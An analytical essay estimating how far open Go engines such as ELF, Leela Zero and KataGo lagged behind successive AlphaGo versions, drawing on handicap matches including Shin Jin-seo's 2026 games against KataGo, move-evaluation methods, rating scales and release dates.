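Handicaps were even larger at a 2026 event, where an engine running on a single graphics card gave stones to top professionals, according to posts in *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum. They lost two games with five stones and won with four, and a three-stone game ended on time, possibly because of a technical fault. One poster thought the five-stone losses included mistakes that professionals don't normally make. Another suspected the developers had trained the engine to set traps for humans rather than play the best moves. Such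 an engine could give more stones than a stronger one that played normally.

The main obstacle to measuring the lag with handicaps is that DeepMind published no handicap games between AlphaGo and a professional. Its first AlphaGo paper did report games in which AlphaGo gave other programs four stones, winning 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. An open engine could repeat the Pachi test, since Pachi is still available, but a score of 99% is again too one-sided to measure much. The test would also apply only to the AlphaGo of 2015, since no later version played it.

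### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match, with a two-stone handicap he had chosen himself. He won 2–1, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported, and became the first human to win an official match against KataGo under that handicap. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that humans can't beat AI in an even game but that three stones would favour him.

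Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’*. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin had five hours plus one 30-second overtime period. The organisers also prevented KataGo from computing during Shin's turn, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported.

None of these accounts names KataGo's network. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo could reportedly weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. That is 1,300 per second, fewer than the 1,700 playouts per second a user reported in 2020 with two older graphics cards. If the newspaper's variations are playouts, KataGo was probably running a much larger network than the 2020 user's.

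| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Points Shin lost from an 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned about 28.8 points behind | about 47 |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

The 28.8 points are an engine's estimate at the moment of resignation, and the starting advantage is also an estimate. Yangcheng Evening News reports a starting advantage of about 17 points and says the second game lasted 299 moves, not 290.

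In the first game, KataGo answered Shin's opening move with an unusual approach from three spaces away. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. He later started a fight in the centre, lost five stones in the lower right and never recovered.

In the second game, he chose the flying dagger, the long corner sequence that also distorts matches between engines. He played more than 50 moves of it without error, which settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the middle game, he cut off a large group in the centre, and his estimated winning chance dropped to 89% at one point, but he kept his lead. He avoided big fights in the third game, and his estimated chance never fell below 95%.

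Before the match, Shin Jin-seo had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Afterwards, he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

### How far KataGo is from humans

Three games give only a very rough estimate of the gap. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been as low as 13.5%, he would still have won at least two games one time in 20. If it had been as high as 98.3%, he would have lost at least one game one time in 20. In Elo terms, Shin with two stones could be anywhere from about 320 points weaker than KataGo to about 700 points stronger. FineArt's 90% record on Fox falls just outside this range, but the professionals there had one minute per move, while Shin had five hours per game.

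Converting the stones into Elo adds further uncertainty. The European formula treats two stones as one and a half grades, or 150 of its rating points. These 150 points correspond to 350 Elo points between ratings of 2,700 and 2,850, and to 493 between 2,850 and 3,000. The estimate on the broadcast suggests a higher value. It showed Shin with a 99% chance of winning at the start of the games, which is odds of 99 to 1, or about 800 Elo points. But the estimate assumes both players are at KataGo's level, and such players waste much less of the advantage than a human would.

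If the 2–1 score is taken at face value, Shin with two stones was 120 points stronger than KataGo. KataGo's lead in even games would then be between about 230 and 680 points, depending on how the two stones are converted to points. The ratings on DeepMind's scale imply a much larger gap. Lee Sedol's 1–4 loss would put him at about 3,498 points on that scale, and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero is almost 1,700 points above him. The chain of matches put KataGo's 2020 network more than 2,100 points above him, and KataGo has improved since.

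Shin is almost certainly stronger than Lee Sedol was in 2016, but a 1,400-point lead is implausible. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the engine ratings, since a lead over related programs may not carry over to humans. Handicap games also differ from even games in more than the head start, and KataGo's style suits them badly.

KataGo normally plays as if its opponent were as strong as it is, so from a lost position it has little reason to try risky moves that a human might answer wrongly but another KataGo would refute. Wu added a setting for handicap games to address this. Morse explained to Lantz that KataGo trains for it by playing games in which one side has many more playouts than the other, so it learns which aggressive moves work against a weaker player.

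Morse believed this setting was off in the match, although the odd opening of the first game had at first made him think it was on. He thought it would have made the second game harder for Shin. Viewers who ran KataGo at home with longer thinking times also found different moves in that game. For next year's match, the sponsors are considering turning on the handicap setting and letting KataGo think during the human's turn. If Shin then loses at two stones, the same network will look stronger than it did in 2026.

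Morse said Shin didn't rely on the positions that adversarial programs use to beat KataGo. So the result mostly reflects ordinary play rather than a trick that works against one program. Wu's project has since trained KataGo on the best known of those positions. Shin did have an advantage over AlphaGo's opponents, because anyone can download KataGo and he studied it for months before the match, whereas Lee Sedol and Ke Jie couldn't practise against AlphaGo. Morse pointed out that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to the flying dagger.

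### Allowing for stronger professionals

Professionals have trained with engines since 2017, so a two-stone gap in 2026 isn't the same as one in 2016. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without those ten years of learning, even three stones would have been difficult for a human. On that view, KataGo is more than three stones ahead of the professionals AlphaGo Lee and Master played. Some analysts had predicted that as many as six stones might be needed in 2026, but the match showed that was far too many for Shin.

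Park's estimate is hard to check against ratings. AloneAgainstAll, in *Shin Jinseo*, put Shin in the 3,730s after a defeat in March 2020, and the list's top professional was rated 3,845 by the time of the adversarial-policies paper in 2022. But professional ratings come from games between professionals, so if everyone improved equally by studying the same engines, nobody's rating would rise. A higher rating shows only that a player has improved relative to the others. Engines could measure the improvement by judging the moves of professionals from different years, which requires game records rather than results.

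Adjusting for human progress helps measure the lag only if AlphaGo's lead over humans is known in stones, and it isn't. In 2017, Master might have been able to give Ke Jie one stone, or three. Even if DeepMind had tested this, handicaps would distinguish engines less and less as they approached perfect play. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play, because the margins between the best engines are so small. That is one strong player's opinion, but if it is roughly right, an engine could gain hundreds of Elo points against other engines and still be able to give a human only a fraction of a stone more. Handicap games with professionals might then have distinguished AlphaGo Lee from KataGo, but probably not AlphaGo Master from the 40-block AlphaGo Zero.

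## Judging AlphaGo from its published games

A modern engine can evaluate every move in the record of a handicap game, a hundred or so by each player, whereas the game itself produces only one result. DeepMind published AlphaGo Lee's five games against Lee Sedol, Master's games against professionals and a selection of games that later versions played against themselves. DeepMind's opening library, the AlphaGo teaching tool, also gives Master's evaluations of opening positions. wineandgolover recalled that the developers of Golaxy, a closed Chinese engine, were very confident they had passed AlphaGo, and guessed that they had searched AlphaGo's self-play games for brilliant moves and mistakes.

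Some of these records represent AlphaGo better than others. RobertJasiek opened the 2019 discussion *Different Quality of Play between Current AI and AlphaGo 0* by claiming that the open engines were still much weaker than AlphaGo Zero. The user jann replied that the published Zero games were hard to compare with Leela Zero's play because DeepMind had picked them by hand and used large searches. Bill Spight thought the selection made them scientifically useless. He trusted Master's games against humans more. DeepMind revealed Master's identity only after an impressive run, but it didn't choose the best games from that run.

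### Matching AlphaGo's moves

The simplest test is to show an engine a position from an AlphaGo game and check whether it chooses AlphaGo's move. In *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms* (2019), a thread on Life in 19x19, the user SHKD19 did this with 40 moves by the 20-block and 40-block versions of AlphaGo Zero. SHKD19 tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, PhoenixGo, KataGo and MiniGo (another open engine that follows AlphaGo Zero's method) under the same search limits. In many cases the older engines matched AlphaGo Zero better than the newer ones, which SHKD19 found odd.

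jann objected that the test assumes what it is supposed to find out. If AlphaGo Zero's move is the right answer by definition, no engine can score better than AlphaGo Zero. xela suggested that the newer engines might choose different moves because they had become stronger than AlphaGo Zero. A falling match rate fits that explanation, but it also fits an engine that has become worse, so the rate alone can't decide between them.

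The test also counts a different but equally good move as a miss. jlt looked at the 36th move of one AlphaGo Zero game, which none of the tested engines had found. A 15-block Leela Zero network didn't consider it either and chose a point next to it. When jlt played AlphaGo Zero's move on the board, the network rated it only 0.3% better than its own choice.

lightvector added that AlphaGo Zero might have searched far more positions per move than the engines in the test. He had this from a Reddit comment and hadn't verified it. Engines sometimes change their preferred move in a very deep search, occasionally to one that had received no playouts at all early on. An engine with a small search could therefore miss AlphaGo Zero's move even if its network were just as good.

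Forty moves is also a small sample. An engine that matches 20 of them has a match rate of 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points. The difference between 18 matches and 24 could easily be luck.

jann proposed checking how often the engines match one another, which would show what an ordinary rate of agreement looks like. SHKD19 liked the idea but had no time to compare 20 or so networks with each other.

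*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) provides a rough substitute. It reports how often KataGo's most probable move without search was also its first choice after a search of 100,000 visits per position. In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the final 40-block network agreed with its own search in 123 of 212 positions, or 58%. An early 20-block network agreed in 118, or 56%. Across four games and four networks, the rates ran from 53% to 64%. These figures don't measure agreement with AlphaGo, but if a network differs from its own search this often, frequent disagreement with another program isn't surprising.

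Egri-Nagy and Törmänen wanted to measure a network's strength without playing any matches. The search corrects the network's first impressions, so a stronger network should need less correction. Besides counting changed first choices, they measured how far the search moved all the probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here *p(a)* is the probability the network gave move *a*, and *π(a)* is that move's share of the search's visits. Suppose the search gives two moves 90% and 10% of the visits. The divergence is 0.51 if the network gave them 50% each, and 0.04 if it gave them 80% and 20%. KataGo's late 40-block network had a lower average divergence than its early 20-block network on one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs.

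This method can't rate AlphaGo, because it needs the network's probabilities before the search, and a game record shows only the move AlphaGo played. Even with those probabilities, a low divergence would not prove strength, because divergence also depends on the length of the search. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed the position at move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol with different visit counts. Very short searches gave rather different probabilities, and in longer searches the divergence grew with the number of visits.

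### Measuring the points each move loses

A stronger engine can also estimate how much each of AlphaGo's moves cost. This engine, the judge, doesn't need to agree with AlphaGo's choice, so two equally good moves both get a loss of zero. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen define the effect of a move as

$$\delta(a) = \mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}}$$

where *μ* is the judge's estimate of the final score, in points, for the player who makes the move. If the estimate falls from 3.0 points ahead to 2.4, the effect is −0.6. A tester can average the effects of all the player's moves in a game.

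With a perfect judge, no move could have a positive effect, because even the best move only preserves the score already available. A positive effect therefore means the judge's earlier estimate was wrong, as when Leela Zero rated AlphaGo Zero's move higher only after jlt had played it. A test should report how often such errors appear.

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, so in won positions it often gave away points it didn't need, which distorts the average. Commentators first took these slack moves for mistakes. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say this kind of play starts at a win rate of about 98%, so a tester should stop counting moves once AlphaGo reaches it.

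Measuring the loss in win rate instead of points creates a different problem. For example, a one-point mistake may lower the win rate by 5% early in the game and by 50% near the end. *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go* (Neubauer, 2024) concludes that neither measure is always preferable, because both estimate an unknown outcome.

"Points" can mean the average final score or the lead, which is the number of points that would make the chances even. Suppose a player will lose by one point 80% of the time and win by 30 points the other 20%, after capturing a large group. The average score is 5.2 points in the player's favour, but the lead puts the player behind by about one point. Neubauer uses the lead. KataGo's score estimate was originally closer to the average. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector offered to train KataGo to predict the lead as well, which would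 make self-play several percent less efficient. Point losses from different versions of KataGo may therefore not be comparable.

There seems to be no published average of this kind for AlphaGo Lee, Master or Zero. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed one of AlphaGo's games but reported only the hit rates. Their averages come from online games in which they were trying to detect players who secretly used an engine:

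| Player | Average effect per move, in points |
|---|---|
| Two strong humans, probably without an engine | about −0.65 each |
| Two players in one game, both probably using an engine | −0.25 and −0.20 |
| One player probably using an engine, up to move 61 | −0.16 |

Differences between strong engines must be much smaller than the gap between engines and humans in this table. If KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, as Morse believes, it loses at most about 14 points per game, or 0.14 per move over 100 moves. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in 2026 also suggest that the differences are small. He lost a net 14 points or so to KataGo over 145 moves in one game and 7 over 110 moves in the other, or about 0.10 and 0.06 per move. Master and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero could easily differ by only a few hundredths of a point per move.

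If the loss on a single move has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, measuring the average loss to within 0.02 points would take about 2,400 moves. Master's 60 online games would supply that many if about 40 of its moves per game came before the 98% mark. AlphaGo Lee's five games might supply 400, enough to measure the average to within about 0.05 points. The true errors would be larger because moves in the same game are not independent.

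### Why the judge favours its relatives

An engine that judges other players' moves underestimates the mistakes it would make itself. If KataGo and another engine misjudge a position in the same way, KataGo's estimate shows no loss from the other engine's bad move, and it may penalize an engine that plays correctly there. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's cheat detection also relies on similarity to KataGo, treating players as suspects when their moves score almost as well as KataGo's first choices.

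Some shared mistakes are well known. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that KataGo and nearly every other engine researchers could test misjudged groups that loop back on themselves. Extra training examples have corrected most of these evaluations, but he still expects some configurations to fool the network. Barchilon (2020), in *AlphaGo, KataGo, and the future of AI*, quotes him as saying more generally that the AlphaZero training loop has practical problems exploring and discovering moves. If AlphaGo played a good move of a kind KataGo had never learned to consider, KataGo might count it as a mistake.

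Even a deep search can make reading errors. Spight noted in RobertJasiek's thread that ELF's published commentaries on human games typically used over 100,000 playouts for a top choice with few competitors, but still contained reading errors in which the human's move was demonstrably better.

A strong program can be a less accurate judge than its reputation suggests. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives an example from the board game awari, for which researchers had a database of perfect play. When they checked the two best programs against it, the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, though people had assumed they were almost perfect. Go has no such database for the full board, so testers can only look for a judge's errors with deeper searches and other engines.

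To avoid a fixed formula for turning moves into strength, Neubauer trained a neural network to predict the winner of a player's next game from KataGo's internal representation of the player's moves in recent games. Its average log-likelihood was −0.58, about the same as that of Glicko-2, a rating system that uses only wins and losses. This corresponds to giving the actual result a probability of about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

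For players with few earlier games, Neubauer's model scored −0.55, better than Glicko-2's −0.64. This is encouraging for AlphaGo, which also has few games on record. But he designed the model to rate people and trained it on rated competitive games. Using it to rate AlphaGo would be extrapolation unless someone retrained it on games between superhuman engines with known ratings.

### What reviewers saw in AlphaGo Lee's moves

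Strong players have also reviewed AlphaGo's games. In wineandgolover's thread, Uberdude judged that Leela Zero and KataGo, even when limited to tens of thousands of playouts, were stronger than AlphaGo Lee had been in its match. He said he had no solid proof, but he found the newer engines' sequences convincing where they disagreed with AlphaGo Lee.

His most specific example was a peep (a move that threatens to cut the opponent's stones apart) that surprised commentators in the second game in 2016. According to Uberdude, both Leela Zero and the teaching tool rate it as an overplay that would have turned out badly if Lee Sedol had resisted. The teaching tool's evaluation is more useful here because it comes from a later AlphaGo and doesn't depend on an open engine.

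He also compared the programs' playing habits. After a common approach to a corner stone, a player can protect a cutting point with a solid connection or a looser one called a hanging connection. Early versions of Leela Zero usually played the hanging connection, but later ones switched to the solid connection, which forces the opponent to answer. AlphaGo Zero also usually plays the solid connection, while AlphaGo Lee played the hanging one. Uberdude took this as a sign that AlphaGo Lee was at an earlier stage of the same development. Kirby, in *How strong is Leela Zero compared to AlphaGo?*, wondered whether the change meant that the top engines had passed AlphaGo's stronger versions too.

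The habit doesn't support Kirby's suggestion, because AlphaGo Zero and the later engines make the same choice. It is moderate evidence about AlphaGo Lee, but engines can change an opening preference without becoming much stronger. AlphaGo Lee had also learned from human games, so it didn't develop the same way Leela Zero did.

Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78 of the fourth game, the only one he won, shows that an open engine could share AlphaGo Lee's weaknesses. A post in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move"* (2018) describes Leela Zero playing both sides from that position. Its first replies to the wedge were the same as AlphaGo's in the match. Uberdude pointed out that the wedge fails if Black answers correctly, so Leela Zero had evidently not found the right answer at that search size either. The game is therefore poor evidence that Leela Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee by March 2018.

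### David Wu's judgement in 2020

In 2020, Wu thought KataGo was "very likely" much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and likely stronger than AlphaGo Zero, according to a later summary of his comment. It makes sense that he was more confident about AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind rated almost 1,450 points below the 40-block Zero. The summary doesn't include his reasons, but his interviews suggest some plausible ones.

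In autumn 2020 Wu told the Chinese Go platform 弈客 (Yike) that a single RTX 2080 Ti and a few months should be enough to train an engine from nothing to a strong professional level or perhaps beyond, which he said was the level AlphaGo Lee had reached (弈客, *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身*, 2020). Three months on one card is 0.25 GPU-years, less than a fifth of what he estimated for KataGo's 2019 run. If he was right, KataGo's main networks should be much stronger than AlphaGo Lee. But he was discussing how much computing training requires, and didn't describe a test against AlphaGo's games.

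Wu told Go Magic that DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaGo Zero's method plain to show how well it worked, which left many easy improvements for others. One of his first changes let the network combine information from the whole board in a single layer. In the original design, each layer processed only neighbouring points, so information needed many layers to cross the board.

Another user in wineandgolover's thread similarly argued that KataGo had very likely passed the 40-block AlphaGo Zero on equal hardware. The user credited KataGo's Go-specific inputs, which cover ladders and liberties (the empty points next to a group), and its training on the score.

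These arguments explain why KataGo could be stronger for its size, but they don't measure the difference. Wu's judgement agrees with the chain of matches, which puts KataGo's June 2020 network ahead of the 40-block Zero at equal playouts, but the two aren't independent because Wu ran most of those matches himself. Eric Jang, who set out to rebuild AlphaGo, says in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that he isn't certain KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

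### A sounder test

A tester could get a better answer by comparing AlphaGo with other engines in the same positions. The test would start with every position in which Master had to move in its games against humans, up to the point where its win rate reached 98%. Each control engine would choose its own move there. A current KataGo network would then evaluate the position after each move, and the difference between AlphaGo's move *a* and the control's move *b* would be

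$$d = \delta(a) - \delta(b) = \mu_{\text{after }a} - \mu_{\text{after }b}$$

When moves are compared from the same position, the estimate for the position before the move cancels out, along with any error in it. Using the same positions also matters because, as Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note, average effects depend on the type of game. A quiet game offers fewer chances to lose points than a large fight.

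The controls need known ratings on both sides of AlphaGo's likely strength. KataGo's final network of June 2019 and its 40-block networks of day 117 and day 157 span about 1,000 rating points on Wu's scale, so their average losses per move would show how much loss corresponds to a given rating difference. The controls should also include Leela Zero's LZ272 and ELF's final network, to measure the judge's bias. Wu guessed that LZ272 belongs between 1,250 and 1,450. If its average loss suggested a rating of 1,000, the judge would be underrating it by roughly 250 to 450 points, and might underrate AlphaGo by a similar amount.

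The judge needs a much deeper search than the controls, for example 100,000 visits after each move. It should search each resulting position separately, because a value based on a few visits is unreliable. For 2,400 positions, each with a move from AlphaGo and one from each of five controls, that is at most 14,400 searches. A V100 making 1,800 playouts per second would need about nine days, and a larger network would take longer. The tester should repeat part of the test with a judge from another family and report both results.

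The tester can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole games at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time. Drawing single moves would make the error look too small, because moves in the same game depend on each other. The tester should report AlphaGo's rating with this error, the disagreement between the judges, and the thinking time used in the games. Master's online games were fast, so a rating based on them would describe its strength at that speed and on DeepMind's hardware.

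The same procedure would have a much wider margin of error for AlphaGo Lee, because only five games are available. It would probably overestimate AlphaGo Zero's strength, since DeepMind chose which games to publish. If KataGo chose better moves than AlphaGo Zero even in those games, this selection would strengthen the case for KataGo.

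## Choosing the dates and calculating the lag

The lag is the difference between two dates, and anyone estimating it has to choose both, even with a reliable rating for AlphaGo. DeepMind trained each version, showed it in public and described it in print at different times, and any of these could be the start date. For an open network, the end date can be when its developers finish training it, when they release it, or when other people have good evidence of its strength. Where the sources give only a month, using the middle of that month is accurate to within about two weeks.

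### The start date

AlphaGo Zero shows how much the start date can matter. Nature received the paper on 7 April 2017, accepted it on 13 September and published it online on 18 October, according to dates that another user copied from the journal's website into pookpooi's (2017) Life in 19x19 thread, *AlphaGo second paper released*. DeepMind's announcement by Silver and Hassabis is also dated 18 October. So DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper before the older version, Master, beat Ke Jie in May.

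Facebook released ELF OpenGo's first network, the prototype, on 2 May 2018, as Tian records in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*. That is 6.5 months after Nature published the AlphaGo Zero paper and almost 13 months after DeepMind submitted it in April 2017, so the choice of starting date doubles the lag for the same engine and network. But the submission date is weak evidence of what DeepMind had by then. Authors often add results during review, so the 40-block run may have finished after that date.

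The lag behind Master can be measured from its online wins around the new year of 2017, its win over Ke Jie in May, or DeepMind's description of its design in the AlphaGo Zero paper in October. Tian dates Master to May 2017. ELF's first network came out 16 months after the online games but only 11 or 12 months after the Ke Jie match.

The lag behind AlphaGo Lee can be counted from the match in March 2016 or from the publication of a method that outsiders could follow. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, write that attempts to replicate the first AlphaGo "really went nowhere". They blame the training data, hundreds of thousands of games by strong players that outsiders found hard to get. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and volunteer projects soon followed. ELF was first released 26 months after the Lee Sedol match and 7 months after the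 AlphaGo Zero paper.

Despite the missing data, pookpooi guessed in October 2017 that two closed programs, DeepZenGo and FineArt, were within one handicap stone of AlphaGo Lee. If so, some companies had come close to AlphaGo within 19 months of the match, but the public still lacked an open program of similar strength.

Counting the lag from the match measures how long the public waited for an open program as strong as the one it had watched, while counting from publication measures how long outsiders took to rebuild the program once they had a description. Counting from publication is fairer to the developers of open engines, but it leaves out the months when DeepMind had the program and nobody else knew how it worked.

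### The end date

The choice of end date hardly matters for ELF's first network. Tian and colleagues trained it in April 2018, and Facebook released it on 2 May. By 9 May, Leela Zero's volunteers had tested it against their newest network, and ELF's had won 94.2% of the games, according to a post in *LZ's progression*.

Facebook AI Research (2019) announced the final ELF network on 13 February 2019, and the paper has the same date.

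KataGo's dates are less precise because its notes give the months of its training runs but not the exact days. When lightvector announced the 2019 network, he said users still faced poor Windows support and a dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics cards. He hoped to remove both obstacles within weeks. If the open engine must be one that anyone can run, the lag would end a little later than the release.

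For the 2020 network, the end date could fall anywhere within about half a year. The network grew stronger throughout the run, and Wu released intermediate versions. The notes list their ratings by day of training, but the run paused at times, so those days can't be converted exactly into calendar dates.

This table gives the months from each start date to each release:

| Start date | ELF, first network (2 May 2018) | ELF, final network (13 February 2019) | KataGo (June 2019) | KataGo (June 2020) |
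|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee's match, March 2016 | 26 | 35 | 39 | 51 |
| Master's online games, January 2017 | 16 | 25 | 29 | 41 |
| Zero paper submitted, 7 April 2017 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 38 |
| Master's match with Ke Jie, May 2017 | 11–12 | 21 | 25 | 37 |
| Zero paper published, 18 October 2017 | 6.5 | 16 | 20 | 32 |

These numbers are based only on dates. To treat one as a lag, an estimator also has to show that the network had become as strong as the AlphaGo version in question.

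### Two readings of one rating

The chain of engine matches is linked to DeepMind's scale by assuming that ELF's final network was as strong as the 20-block AlphaGo Zero. The chain used a rating of about 4,884 points for that version, which a forum user read from its published curve. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts the rating at around 4,500, based on the learning curve in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

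The 384-point difference is larger than the sampling error of any match in the chain. The 20-block Zero is 26 points above Master with the higher reading and 358 points below it with the lower one. The estimated lead of KataGo's 20-block network of June 2020 over the 40-block AlphaGo Zero falls from 468 points to 84.

The lower reading is probably too low for a comparison with Master, because it comes from games at 0.4 seconds per move. The 20-block Zero would probably have had a higher rating at Master's five seconds per move, but nobody outside DeepMind can say by how much.

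Each version of AlphaGo can therefore have two end dates. The earliest defensible date rates the 20-block Zero at 4,884 points and assumes that ELF's final network was equally strong. The cautious date rates the 20-block Zero at 4,500 points and assumes that ELF's final network was 200 points weaker. In both cases, the open network has to reach the AlphaGo version's rating at equal playouts.

### When Leela Zero passed each version

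Leela Zero's date is the hardest to choose because the engine improved in many small steps. On 10 May 2018, Vargo predicted in *LZ's progression* that Leela Zero could pass ELF's first network in three or four weeks. He was extrapolating from Leela Zero's promotion matches, which exaggerated its progress. In August, its network no. 172 still lost about 70% of its games against ELF's first network.

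Leela Zero's network of 25 April 2018 was 538 to 844 points below ELF's final network. That is 300 to 610 points above AlphaGo Lee with the higher reading, but with the lower reading it could be anywhere from 83 points below to 223 above. By August, Leela Zero had reached network no. 172, which was about 146 points below ELF's first network and so 216 to 296 below the final one. Even under the cautious assumptions, no. 172 had at least 4,004 points, 265 more than AlphaGo Lee. Leela Zero had therefore almost certainly passed AlphaGo Lee at equal playouts by August 2018, 29 months after the Lee Sedol match.

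Leela Zero reached the level of the 20-block AlphaGo Zero around February 2019, if ELF's final network had that level. In the Leela Zero project's test after ELF's release, the 40-block network LZ204 was about 99 points ahead of ELF at equal visits. With the higher reading, LZ204 would also have passed Master. Wu likewise found the last several Leela Zero networks in his pool, which ended at LZ225, well above ELF at 1,600 visits. Equal visits favor the larger network. But in May 2019 a user in *LZ's progression* reported a first impression that LZ226 was stronger than ELF even with 2,500 playouts to ELF's 5,000. That is closer to equal time, because Leela Zero's networks were about half as fast.

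Estimating when Leela Zero matched the 40-block AlphaGo Zero requires extrapolation. On the higher reading, that version is 301 Elo points above ELF's final network, so Leela Zero had 202 points left to gain after LZ204. Posts in the same thread report June 2019 tests that put the real gain at about 5 Elo points per network since no. 174. At that rate, Leela Zero needed about 40 more networks, which would be around no. 244.

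No. 240 became the project's best network on 23 August 2019, and users were testing no. 247 by 11 October. The crossing would fall around September 2019, about 23 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. LZ204's lead over ELF is uncertain by about 75 points either way, so the crossing could have come about 15 networks earlier or later.

Two other results support the figure of 5 points per network. In a 400-game match, LZ240 beat LZ230 by 233 to 167, a gap of 58 points over ten networks. Continuing at the same rate to LZ272 gives about 1,280 points on the scale in KataGo's notes, which is within Wu's rough guess of 1,250 to 1,450.

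The extrapolation still assumes that gains against other Leela Zero networks carry over to AlphaGo. Under the cautious assumptions, Leela Zero had to be 885 points stronger than ELF's final network to match the 40-block Zero, but LZ272 was only about 410 to 610 points stronger. Leela Zero may therefore have passed the strongest AlphaGo in 2019, or it may never have done so.

### The lag for each version

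The lag starts when each version first appeared in public: the match for AlphaGo Lee, the online games for Master and the paper for both Zero networks. The comparisons use equal playouts, mostly 1,200 to 1,600 per move. The evidence for the first row also includes a match at equal time.

| Version and start date | Standard | End date and engine | Evidence | Condition | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
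| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Earliest | 25 April 2018, Leela Zero | 300 to 610 points above | Equal time or playouts | 25 |
| | Cautious | 2 May 2018, ELF's first network | At least 411 points above | Equal playouts | 26 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Earliest | 13 February 2019, ELF's final network | 26 points above | Equal playouts | 25 |
| | Cautious | June 2020, KataGo with 20 blocks | 248 points above | Equal playouts | 41 |
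| AlphaGo Zero (20 blocks), October 2017 | Earliest | 13 February 2019, ELF's final network | Similar training, no games | Equal playouts | 16 |
| | Cautious | 23 August 2019, Leela Zero no. 240 | About 79 points above | Equal playouts | 22 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks), October 2017 | Earliest | About September 2019, Leela Zero no. 244 | Level, by extrapolation | Equal playouts | 23 |
| | Cautious | June 2020, KataGo with 40 blocks | 195 points above | Equal playouts | 32 |

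The AlphaGo Lee dates are only a week apart because ELF's first network was so much stronger than Leela Zero at the time. They still depend on the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in an answer quoted in pookpooi's thread that AlphaGo is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself" because it trains by self-play. The gap might therefore be smaller if measured against an outside engine.

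The estimate for AlphaGo Lee is the most secure of the four. The 20-block Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which implies a gap of at least about 600 points. Even if the gap were only 600 points, ELF's first network would be about 250 points above AlphaGo Lee on the cautious assumption about ELF.

The date for Master is the least certain. The earliest date relies on a 26-point lead, and the cautious date is 16 months later. The real crossing probably came between the two. Even on the cautious assumptions, some of KataGo's networks had reached Master's level after about 47 days of the run that started in December 2019. That would have been between January and April 2020, but the date for the final networks is firmer.

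### Which choice moves the result most

The next table shows how many months each choice adds to or subtracts from the earliest estimate when the other choices stay the same.

| Choice | AlphaGo Lee (25) | Master (25) | Zero, 20 blocks (16) | Zero, 40 blocks (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date: the Zero paper's publication for Lee and Master, its submission for Zero | −19 | −9 | +6 | +6 |
| Engine: the next engine to reach that level | under +1 | +4 | +4 | +3 to +6 |
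| Condition: equal time, with one V100 for the open engine | under +1 | +11 to +16 | +11 to +16 | +5 to +9 |
| Standard of proof: the cautious date | under +1 | +16 | +6 | +9 |

For AlphaGo Lee, the start date affects the lag far more than anything else does. The lag is about two years counting from the match but six months counting from the AlphaGo Zero paper, because Leela Zero took only that long to reach AlphaGo Lee's level. People who agree on how strong the programs were can therefore still get different lags.

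For the later AlphaGo versions, the lag depends most on the playing conditions and the standard of proof. With the same time per move, ELF's final network on one V100 would trail the 20-block AlphaGo Zero on four TPUs by an estimated 332 to 664 points. ELF's final network would have about 839 points on the scale in KataGo's notes, 69 below KataGo's network of June 2019, so a 20-block open network would need between 1,171 and 1,503 points to make up the difference. KataGo's 20-block networks had 1,176 points after 27.5 days of the new run and 1,513 after 92 days. Both date from between the turn of 2020 and June 2020, 11 to 16 months after ELF's final release.

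The choice of engine, whether ELF, Leela Zero or KataGo, changes the estimated lag least, by six months at most, because one engine usually followed another quickly. The choice of network within a project matters more. If an estimator accepts ELF's first network as a match for the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, although it was 70 to 150 points weaker than ELF's final network, the lag falls from 16 months to 6.5.

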